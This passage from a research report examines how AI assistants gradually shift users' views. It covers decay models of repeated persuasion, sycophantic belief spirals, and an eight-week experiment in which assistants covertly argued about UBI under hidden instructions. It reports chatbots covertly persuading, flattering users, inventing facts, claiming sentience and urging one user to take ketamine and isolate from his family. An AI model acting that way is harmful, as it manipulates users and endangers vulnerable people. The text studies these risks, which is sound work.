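### Whether slow change is harder to notice

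These studies don't show that slow change is especially hard to notice, because none of them compared a slow change with a sudden one of the same size. Wolfe and Williams' students changed their minds during one reading session, and the Swedish participants did so within minutes, yet many of them didn't notice. The surveys covered years, but nobody knows whether respondents changed their views gradually or in a single week.

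If people assume that their opinions are stable unless something suggests otherwise, as Ross's theory holds, then a long one-sided text should at least make them ask whether their views have moved, while a few sentences about rent in an answer about something else should not. Over longer periods, however, the theory suggests that people may be more likely to recognize a slow change, because they expect to change over a decade, as Markus's parents did. A slow change also leaves more time for outside reminders, such as an old petition or a brother who remembers what the voter said last Christmas.

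Researchers could test this by giving one group a set of arguments in a single sitting and another group the same arguments in small pieces over two months. Both groups would state their opinions beforehand and try to recall them afterwards, at the same times. The comparison would be fair only if the two groups' opinions had moved by about the same amount, which is hard to arrange.

People who see a fabricated video probably misjudge how much their views have changed too. A viewer of the fake Ossoff clip may come to think less of the senator and remember never having liked him. But the viewer knows he watched the clip, and if he learns it was fake, he can ask himself whether it affected him. It is harder for the voter to do this because he has no particular answer to reconsider.

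Research on memory also leaves open whether a person's standard of fairness moves along with their views. Wolfe and Williams and the Lund researchers tested whether people remember their opinions, not whether their standard of fairness had shifted. The nearest evidence comes from Jakesch and colleagues' study of a slanted writing assistant, in which fewer people noticed the slant if they agreed with it. But this compares different people, so it can't show that any one person's standard moved.

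## Whether small shifts add up or fade

Small pushes add up only if part of each one is left when the next arrives. Say that an assistant moves the voter's view of rent control by s points every time the subject comes up, and that a fraction r of any shift survives until the next time. After the first push he has moved s points. By the second push that has shrunk to sr, and the new push brings the total to s + sr. The third brings it to s + sr + sr², and after n pushes the total is

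s(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

Because r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as the pushes go on, and the total levels off at s/(1 − r).

If one conversation a month moves him 10 points and 40 per cent of the shift survives each month, his total shift is 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third. The total never exceeds 17, and it drops below 7 before the next conversation. Weekly conversations leave less time for fading. At the same rate of decay, about 81 per cent of a shift survives a week, so the total can approach about five times the shift from a single conversation.

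A weekly push of 10 points would then move him more than 50 points, which is hard to believe. But a slant hidden in ordinary help would push much less. An extra claim or two in an answer might move him about 0.6 points, judging by the *Science* experiments. The table shows where the total shift from repeated pushes of that size would level off.

| How often he gets a push | Share left at the next push | Ceiling, in multiples of one push | Ceiling for 0.6-point pushes |
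|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 40% | 1.7 | 1 point |
| Weekly | 81% | 5.3 | 3 points |
| Daily | 97% | 34 | 20 points |

Frequency therefore matters as much as strength. Hardly anyone asks about rent control every day, so the bottom row is more relevant to a broad lean, such as one for or against business, that could affect answers on many subjects.

On all three schedules, the total shift also reaches about 94 per cent of its maximum within three months, so a year of slanted answers would have little more effect than three months of them. If the assistant then became neutral, 60 per cent of the shift would disappear in a month.

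This assumes that shifts fade at the same rate, that every push is equally strong and that nobody argues the other side. Each assumption could be wrong, and some of the errors would overstate the total shift while others would understate it.

### How long the effect of one conversation lasts

The figure of 40 per cent a month comes from the *Science* experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o about British policies, and found that 36 per cent of the immediate effect remained in one batch of conversations and 42 per cent in another. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained after a month in the experiment on Harris and Trump.

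Velez and colleagues tracked the decay more closely in a pilot. For nine days in July 2026, participants were paid to discuss social media with a chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later, 0.06 after eight weeks, and 0.03 after nine, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Given the margins of error, a constant rate of decay fits these figures reasonably well.

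By contrast, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an effect that lasted. GPT-4 Turbo argued with people about a conspiracy theory they had named, answering the evidence they gave for it. In the first study, a conversation of about eight minutes lowered belief by 16.8 points more than a conversation on a neutral topic did. Ten days and two months later, belief had not changed significantly since the conversation. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up surveys had gone back to their old belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

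| Subject of the conversation | Time since | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| British policies, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Harris or Trump | 1 month | about a third |
| Social media and mental health | 3 weeks | 58% |
| Social media and mental health | 9 weeks | 16%, possibly none |
| A conspiracy theory | 2 months | nearly all |
| British policies, with several models | 5–10 months | 14% |

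The conspiracy conversations were about whether something had happened, while most of the others were about how far people favoured a policy or a candidate. People may remember why a piece of evidence is worthless for longer than they keep a general feeling about a policy. There was a hint of the same difference in the social media pilot. Eight weeks on, people who had talked to the one-sided chatbot were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and more than half of that initial shift remained. Their slight shift on whether social media does more good than harm had disappeared. Velez and colleagues had not registered a plan for the pilot in advance, and differences between single questions are often due to chance. If the pattern is real, a slant would build up more in people's beliefs about the facts than in the positions they say they hold.

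*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports lasting changes in moral judgement, but this is weaker evidence of persistence than it sounds. The chatbot pushed only 47 people towards more lenient judgements, and the follow-up came after two weeks. At a decay of 60 per cent a month, about two thirds of an effect would remain by then, and the sample is too small to distinguish that reliably from no decay.

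### A part that may not fade

The last row of the table is evidence against a constant rate of decay. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had argued with an AI, a debater or a canvasser, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again. For most, about ten months had passed. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the AI's effect had shrunk by 60 per cent every month, about a tenth of a point would have been left after five months and nothing measurable after ten. It seems that either most of the change fades quickly and a little of it stays, or most people go back to their old view and a few don't.

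If that remnant never fades, it grows without limit as the pushes continue. Suppose 1.4 points of the monthly 10-point push are permanent, and the rest fades fast enough to leave 4 points in total after a month. The fading part levels off at about 12 points, but the permanent part keeps growing by 1.4 points every month. After a year, the voter has moved 29 points instead of 17.

Caution about the 29 figure is fair, because the remaining effect could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and one follow-up can't show whether it is permanent or fading slowly. The one-month and ten-month figures also come from different experiments with different models. The same researchers found no lasting effect on donations. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were not detectably more generous when they had a new chance to give about four and a half months later.

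### Weaker pushes and opposing arguments

The tenth conversation about rent control will repeat much of what the voter heard in the first nine. He may also agree with the assistant by then. In the experiment on Harris and Trump, talking to a chatbot that supported one's own candidate had little effect, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a similar result from an experiment in which GPT-4 tried to strengthen or weaken 1,968 people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. GPT-4 made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident.

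The scale may explain part of this, since a voter who already gives Harris 95 out of 100 has little room to move up. Still, if the results also hold for repeated pushes, a slanted assistant could move opponents of a policy to the middle much more easily than it could turn them into firm supporters. The formula would then overstate the total shift for anyone who starts near the middle.

Each push could also have more effect over time. Barnes's argument depends on people trusting an assistant more the longer they use it. A view may also change only after several pushes. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) suggests that a few interactions are unlikely to change a strongly held view, and that researchers may need to study many interactions over a long period. In such a case, a short experiment would find no effect, even if a long one would find a large effect.

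The measured decay partly reflects opposing arguments, because participants read the news and talked to their neighbours between surveys, but it doesn't reflect a determined effort to argue the other side. If a tenants' group makes the opposite case to the voter as often and as well as the assistant makes its own, the two effects cancel out. Someone who gets most of his information from one assistant hears fewer opposing arguments than the participants did, so his shifts may fade more slowly.

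### Experiments with repeated conversations

The obvious test is to have people discuss one subject with a chatbot repeatedly. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of such conversations. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four ten-turn conversations, a week apart, about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Each person kept the same subject and model for all four. Afterwards participants rated, among other things, how far the conversation had changed their opinion and how strongly they still held their original arguments.

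Other researchers can use the data to study how people's reactions develop over a month, but the design is a poor test of whether small shifts add up. It relies on people's own reports of how far their views have moved, which are often wrong, and it has no comparison group that talked about something else. The models also had no assigned position to argue, so one person's shift could cancel out another's. Their hidden instructions were to point out fallacies in the participant's first message, keep later replies to about 100 words and never let the participant change the subject. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four conversations, and those who dislike being argued with were presumably among the first to leave.

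Velez and colleagues' main study had a comparison group, and its weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over eight weeks, but participants received few attempts to persuade them. None of these experiments compared a control group with people who had a full-length persuasive conversation about the same policy every week for months.

### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

Research on slanted media has tested more exposure. Political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (Kalla also worked on Velez and colleagues' study) paid regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American channel, to watch its more liberal rival CNN. Picot interviewed them about the study in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. The researchers used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and hardly any CNN. From those willing to switch, they randomly selected a group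 to receive $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks in September 2020, typically for seven hours a week. Quizzes about the programmes confirmed that people were watching.

Three days after the payments ended, the researchers surveyed both groups. The CNN viewers were 7 points more likely to support voting by mail and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, Yale Alumni Magazine reports. Their rating of Donald Trump on a "feeling thermometer", a scale that normally runs from 0 to 100, fell by 3 points, but their vote did not change.

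That is about 28 hours of television for a 3-point change in feelings about Trump. In the *Nature* experiment, a chat of roughly six minutes moved opposing voters by 2 to 4 points on a similar scale. The comparison isn't fair, because the researchers measured the chatbot's effect soon after the chat, and devoted Fox viewers are hard to persuade. But if the effects of 28 hours of viewing had simply added up, the total change would surely have been larger.

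Broockman and Kalla wrote that two months later the effects had "largely receded as treated participants primarily returned to their prior viewing habits" (quoted in News Literacy Matters, 2022). Kalla has called the later data inconclusive. The experiment can't show whether the shifts faded by themselves or watching Fox again persuaded people to return to their earlier views.

CNN can influence people the way a slanted assistant can, without saying anything false. Broockman and Kalla attribute part of this influence to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which each channel reports the facts that suit its side and leaves out those that don't. For instance, CNN gave more time to the pandemic, and Fox gave more to racial protests.

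However, the experiment differs greatly from using an assistant. These viewers knew that CNN was hostile to Trump, and many had heard him say so for years, whereas someone using an assistant may not suspect a lean. The experiment also replaced one slanted source with another, so it measures the gap between the two. After a month of CNN, viewers were more inclined to doubt that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad, having seen some of what Fox left out. A person who uses only one assistant doesn't have that comparison to help them detect a lean.

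### Seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed

An experiment on the social network X is more like ordinary use of an assistant, because people kept using a service they had chosen for their own reasons. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The chronological feed showed the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithmic feed, X's default, reordered those posts and added others. The main analysis covers 4,965 people.

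Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on the overall index. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Zelensky. The slant behind this shift was modest, with conservative posts making up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one, though the algorithm also cut posts from news outlets by more than half.

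Participants' party allegiance did not change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. Philine Widmer, another of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that the effects were small by the usual conventions but had appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used such feeds for years. The effects may not grow in proportion to time on the feed, however. If 60 per cent of any shift fades each month, an effect reaches 77 per cent of its maximum in seven weeks, and years of use would raise it only from 0.12 SD to about 0.16.

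People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not become less conservative, which suggests that more than simple decay was involved. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. Users assigned to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feed after the algorithm was turned off. When the researchers compared what each group would have seen on the chronological feed at the end of the seven weeks, they found 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts for those who had been on the algorithmic feed. But nobody went through both switches, and people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who keep the default, as the researchers acknowledge.

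About half the posts in the algorithmic feed were political, a far larger share than in most people's conversations with a chatbot, so an assistant with a similar slant would nudge its users far less often. A chatbot also has no list of followed accounts, but it may keep notes on its user, and the user may subscribe to a newsletter it recommended or start asking about a subject it first mentioned. An early nudge would then lead to later ones, and their total effect could keep growing after the first shift had faded.

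## How a user and a model reinforce each other

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her sister hasn't answered a message for a week and may be avoiding her. The assistant sympathises and says that silence can be a way of creating distance. The next evening she asks why her sister is avoiding her, and the assistant lists reasons why people withdraw from relatives. By the end of the month she is asking how to tell their mother that her sister has cut her off. The assistant accepted the premise of each question, and each answer gave her grounds to assume a little more in the next one, though nobody had instructed the assistant to turn her against her sister.

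Dohnány and co-authors use the term "bidirectional belief amplification" for a loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a person's biases reinforce each other. They say this can strengthen harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and isolate them from others. Early influence leads to further influence, as with the accounts that X's users began to follow, but here the user sets the direction.

### Agreement and memory

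The model reinforces the user's beliefs through sycophancy, which comes partly from training. Training makes the kinds of reply that people rate highly more common, and people often like replies that agree with them, so the model becomes more agreeable. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, give the example of a user who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?" The chatbot will probably say yes, and it will probably also say yes to someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. They cite tests on seven families of models, in which the models agreed about 64 per cent of the time when a user simply stated a wrong answer as a belief.

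Saved memory can carry the woman's suspicion into new conversations without her bringing it up again. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models accounts of personal conflicts and checked whether the replies pointed out any wrongdoing by the person asking. Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the student had revealed during that time, increased agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini.

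Memory made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1, so a company can evidently offer it without making a model more agreeable. However, Llama 4 Scout became 15 per cent more agreeable after an invented conversation that had nothing to do with the student, which suggests that a long exchange alone can have this effect. On political subjects, the models' explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the models could infer those views.

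### How a rational person can spiral

One might think that only careless or unwell people would fall into such a loop. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model in which a perfectly logical person does so too. The person wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out thinking that either is equally likely. In fact they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

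1. The user states an opinion. If she is 60 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60 per cent of the time and otherwise says that they are safe.
2. The chatbot finds two facts. Because vaccines are safe, each fact has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to safety, but a 40 per cent chance of pointing to danger, as a report of a severe allergic reaction would.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. An impartial chatbot picks one of the facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
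4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

If vaccines were dangerous, 60 per cent of facts would point to danger, compared with 40 per cent if they were safe. Each alarming report is therefore 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous, so it multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5. Starting from even odds, one report makes her 60 per cent sure of danger, two make her 69 per cent sure and five make her 88 per cent sure. Twelve take her past 99 per cent, the point at which Chandra and colleagues call the spiral catastrophic. She does the arithmetic correctly, but she counts the twelve replies as separate pieces of evidence when the chatbot chose each of them to match what she had said.

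The process speeds up because she voices the fear more often as she becomes surer of it, and each time she receives more support. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Almost no simulated users reached 99 per cent certainty of danger with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic. The other half became sure of the truth only because they happened to voice that opinion first. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer simulated users than a sycophantic one that invented facts equally often.

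Restricting the chatbot to true facts helped but did not solve the problem. With two facts to choose from, at least one will point to danger in 64 per cent of rounds (1 − 0.6²), so the chatbot can usually support the user's fear with a true fact. An impartial chatbot would report an alarming fact in only 40 per cent of rounds. The same kind of selection made accurate stories about vaccine deaths so influential on Facebook.

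Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that chatbots can be sycophantic and estimates from the replies how sycophantic this one is. She was much less likely to spiral, but a chatbot that flattered her in 10 to 50 per cent of its replies still misled her more often than an impartial one did. She recognised heavier flattery more easily. A chatbot limited to true facts did her more harm than one that could make facts up, probably because selective use of true facts is harder to detect.

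Real people may be less vulnerable than the logical user in the simulations, although Chandra and colleagues treat that user as the best case. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot and gives full weight to everything it reports, while the woman in the earlier example may skim half the replies, and her sister may call. They also chose the probabilities arbitrarily, so the simulations show that a spiral doesn't require faulty reasoning, but not how often spirals happen.

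### Experiments on agreement

Batista and Griffiths tested a similar idea on 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is that the numbers go up by two. Participants stated a guess, saw another sequence from a chatbot and guessed again, for three rounds. When the sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule. When GPT-5.1 chose the sequences as it normally would, 5.9 per cent did, about the same as when it was told to confirm every guess.

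Confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 with the normal GPT-5.1 and fell by 56.8 points with the random list. Most of that gap comes from people who saw a sequence such as 10-4-28 and realised they were wrong. The chatbot made people slightly more confident, but it did more harm by keeping them from discovering their mistake.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the loop. Its 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. They said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or did not, and then decided. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together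 than without the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected people to move further apart.

When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot even more sycophantic, people's views converged less but did not diverge. The researchers think that people expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the arguments on the other side. The views of people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those of people who used it less, which supports this explanation. But each decision involved only one conversation, so nobody could bring a strengthened view to a second conversation about the same decision.

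In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot did not grow more certain of their views over time, and were no more certain than those with the neutral one. But the chatbot had no memory and the conversations ranged over 16 possible topics, so a single belief had little chance to build up.

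Participants did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than participants who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others as before. But if the preference for the chatbot grew stronger, the woman might stop discussing her sister with the friend who would have told her to call.

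People may also choose the chatbot that flatters them. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra sycophancy made a chatbot slightly less popular. Both findings can be true if most people like a supportive chatbot but find extra flattery from an already agreeable one tiresome.

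### Small biases that grow with repetition

A loop can also start without flattery. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" slightly more than half the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition algorithm on those answers. Then 50 new people judged 300 sets each. After each judgement, they saw the algorithm's answer and could change their own.

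| Who judged the faces | Share called "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53% |
| Algorithm trained on their answers | 65% |
| New people, before meeting the algorithm | 50% |
| New people, first block with the algorithm | 51% |
| New people, last block with the algorithm | 61% |

The figures for the new participants come from their initial answers, which they gave before seeing the algorithm's answer to the same set, so they weren't copying it. They had gradually learned to judge faces as sadder.

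The algorithm exaggerated the original bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When answers are hard to predict from the faces, choosing the more common answer reduces errors. In an extreme test, the researchers gave the algorithm random answers, 53 per cent of which were "more sad". It classified every set as "more sad" because that answer was right 53 per cent of the time.

People who saw other people's answers instead of the algorithm's did not become more biased. They changed their answers in only 11 per cent of disagreements, compared with 33 per cent for those who saw the algorithm's. The label mattered as well as the content, because people did drift towards "more sad" when the researchers labelled human answers as an AI's.

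In another experiment, participants misjudged how much algorithms influenced them. The 120 participants estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was heading right, with help from several algorithms. One was accurate, and another overestimated by about 25 percentage points. Participants said the accurate one had influenced them more, but the two had influenced them equally. In a follow-up with only the biased algorithm, people's own estimates shifted by about 5 percentage points on average, and the shift grew the longer they used it.

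These experiments link one group's bias to the next group's, but nobody's answers went back into the algorithm that was influencing them. Participants also had no stake in whether a face looked sad. An opinion about one's sister or about rent control may be harder to shift because it has reasons and loyalties behind it. The experiments are better evidence that people can absorb a consistent slant through repetition, without hearing any arguments, than that a user and a model reinforce each other.

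### The model changes too

A model's training stays fixed during a conversation, but its replies depend on its context, the text it is working from, which grows with every message. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety, had them debate another model for ten rounds, then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9 per cent. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 with facts, the figure was 72.7 per cent.

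The researchers also tested behaviour, using tasks in which the model's choice of action implied a position, as booking a vegan restaurant implies a view on veganism. The model's stated positions shifted in the early rounds and then settled, but its behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. A user who checked for drift by asking the model its opinion could therefore conclude that the drift had stopped while the model's recommendations were still changing.

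The opponent in these debates was a model that argued hard on questions where the two had disagreed from the start. A worried user's remarks would presumably have less effect. However, reading alone also had some effect. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its answers to political questions in 27.2 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 13.5 per cent. Such a shift isn't always sycophancy, since the new position may be better supported than the old one. But it means that after a hundred messages the woman may get advice that a new user with the same question would not get.

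### Real conversations

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such patterns in ordinary use. It used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It found severe "reality distortion potential" in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent), for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. About one in 2,100 (0.048 per cent) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean 76,000 severe cases.

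The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright invention was rare. Users usually sought confirmation, received it and built on it, so the distortion grew as the conversation went on. In one group of conversations, users began with a suspicion about a coincidence or technical glitch and ended with an elaborate account of organised surveillance, while the chatbot answered with words like "CONFIRMED". The distortions were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, as in the example of the sister.

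Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they had come to believe something false. Ratings were lower when users regretted acting on the chatbot's advice, for example by sending a message it had drafted. A company that trained directly on such ratings would reward the model for validating users. In a test on artificial prompts, Anthropic's reward model, which scores replies during training, neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

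The rates are rough. The classifier was within one severity level of human reviewers more than 95 per cent of the time, but it could still have confused "moderate" with "severe", and a few false alarms can greatly inflate a rate when the true figure is below one in a thousand. The study could also have missed cases, because the researchers saw each conversation separately, and a belief that grew over months might have looked like a series of harmless exchanges.

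Chandra and colleagues recount one such case, which The New York Times reported in June 2025. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office tasks early that year. Within weeks he was convinced that the world around him was fake and that he had to detach his mind from it to escape. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and break off contact with his family. Torres survived, but the spiral continued even after he came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him, much as sometimes happened to the wary user in the simulations.

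*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. More than 80 per cent of the chatbot's messages contained signs of sycophancy, and in 21 per cent it misrepresented itself as sentient. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations.

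These logs don't prove that flattery caused the delusions, because a person who is becoming delusional may spend more hours with a chatbot and give it more delusions to agree with. Torres's transcripts record what the chatbot told him, but they can't establish what he would have believed without it. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, and they left out logs without evidence of delusions. If 80 per cent of the messages in healthy users' logs were also sycophantic, sycophancy alone could not explain why some users become delusional and others don't.

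Case reports are even weaker evidence of frequency. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases by late 2025. ChatGPT alone now has about a billion weekly users, and some of them would have developed delusions in any year even without a chatbot. Many other people who were harmed have probably never contacted a journalist or a support group.

### Changes that cancel out in the average

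Sycophancy may leave the average view unchanged, unlike a bias that pushes everyone the same way. Batista and Griffiths prove this for logical users who treat a chatbot's examples as independent evidence when the chatbot has picked them to fit each user's current guess. Suppose 1,000 people are each 70 per cent sure of one explanation and 30 per cent sure of the only alternative. About 700 will put forward the first explanation and 300 the second, and the chatbot will supply examples to match. Some people will switch along the way, but after enough rounds about 700 will be nearly certain of the first explanation and 300 of the second. The average belief in the first explanation is still 70 per cent, although everyone's view has changed.

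Such a process might not change an election result, but it would make the voters on each side harder to persuade. To detect it, researchers have to measure how sure people are or check, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, whether people who leaned in opposite directions have moved apart.

Even that check would miss a severe effect on very few people. If a chatbot moved one user in 2,000 by three standard deviations and had no effect on anyone else, the average shift would be 0.0015 standard deviations. A study of 1,500 people would probably include at most one such user. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that advice brings people together can therefore be correct for nearly everyone even if there are rare cases like that of Torres.

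## Eight weeks of covert persuasion in ordinary use

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues gave several thousand American voters an AI assistant to use for whatever they liked. Some of these assistants had hidden instructions to argue against their user's view of universal basic income (UBI). No other experiment comes as close to testing the argument for gradual influence, because the persuasion was secret, slight and mixed in with ordinary help. After eight weeks, the voters' views on UBI had barely changed.

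### The assistant and its instructions

The researchers built their own platform, which resembled ChatGPT or Claude and ran on two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another assistant could bring a summary of their preferences. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the platform, earning small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or looking up economic data. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

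The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

- 1,422 people had an assistant that covertly argued against their position on UBI.
- 1,106 people had the same assistant without the UBI instruction.
- 632 people also had the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI with a chatbot in the final survey.

In every group, anyone who held at least ten conversations in a week, on any subject, received $4.

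Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income (UBI) because they expected opinions on it to move easily. Few Americans have a settled view of it, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. It also fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. An AI company might want to promote it, since a non-profit chaired by Sam Altman has studied basic income as a response to job losses from AI.

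Under the hidden instruction, the assistant was to "weave in one or two sentences" for or against UBI when a conversation already touched on a subject such as taxes or poverty, at most once per conversation. Otherwise, it was not to bring up UBI. A second model checked each mention, and if a closing paragraph about UBI seemed forced, the platform removed it before the user saw it.

### How rarely the assistant made its case

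The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI at least once. They had tested the instruction on 100 opening messages from participants' earlier conversations, and the assistant raised UBI in 30 per cent of them when arguing for it and 23 per cent when arguing against. In live use, it raised UBI in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Some of the earlier conversations were paid tasks about the economy, which may have given the assistant more chances to mention UBI than conversations people start on their own.

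Five weeks in, only a third of the covert group had seen a mention of UBI. The researchers then began leading the platform's daily news digest with an economics story and added suggested economic conversation topics to the home page for all participants. By the end, 60 per cent of the covert group had seen a mention. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching that share without the changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

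Scarce openings were only part of the problem, because the assistant raised UBI in just 11 per cent of the conversations where a classifier judged that the user had offered one. A pushier instruction would have made the assistant use more openings, but with a greater risk that users would notice the persuasion.

The average person in the covert group had about 65 conversations over the eight weeks. UBI came up in roughly two of them, and the assistant clearly argued its assigned side in 1.2 on average, because its arguments against UBI often began by conceding the policy's benefits. The sentences that named UBI had a median length of 54 words per conversation, so a typical person saw perhaps 120 words in total. In the single open conversation, the median was 212 words.

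### How far views moved

At the end, participants used five-point scales to answer three questions about a guaranteed income. The table shows the main results and the immediate effect in the earlier pilot on social media.

| What the researchers compared | Effect (SD) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion on UBI, whole group | 0.034 | 0 to 0.069 |
| Covert persuasion on UBI, estimate for people who received it | 0.068 | 0 to 0.136 |
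| Covert slant on social media, assigned topic | 0.168 | 0.095 to 0.240 |
| One open conversation about UBI | 0.36 | 0.305 to 0.412 |

The covert effect of 0.034 SD is about as large as the effect of a campaign advertisement on how much voters like a candidate. It is barely statistically significant, on a one-sided test. In the hypothetical vote on UBI, the estimated covert effect was a gain of 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. The open conversation's effect was 21 points. The experiment therefore rules out a covert effect anywhere near as large as the open one, but not one large enough to decide a close election.

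The figure for the whole group is an intent-to-treat effect, meaning it includes everyone assigned to the covert assistant, even people who never saw any mention of UBI. Dropping them would bias the comparison, because people who ask a chatbot about their finances differ from people who ask it for recipes. A company trying to shift an electorate would also care most about this figure, since many of its users would never give the assistant an opportunity to raise the subject.

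Assignment to the covert group raised the chance of seeing the assistant argue its side at least once by 51 percentage points. To estimate the effect on people who did see it, the researchers divided the average shift of 0.034 SD by 0.51, assuming the assistant had no effect on anyone else. The result, calculated from unrounded figures, is 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

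So the message was weak as well as rare. Judging by the open conversation, 120 words should have moved people by about 0.2 SD if persuasion rose in proportion to the number of words, but they moved people by a sixth of that. Word for word, a remark about UBI in the middle of household budget advice is evidently much less persuasive than an argument about UBI.

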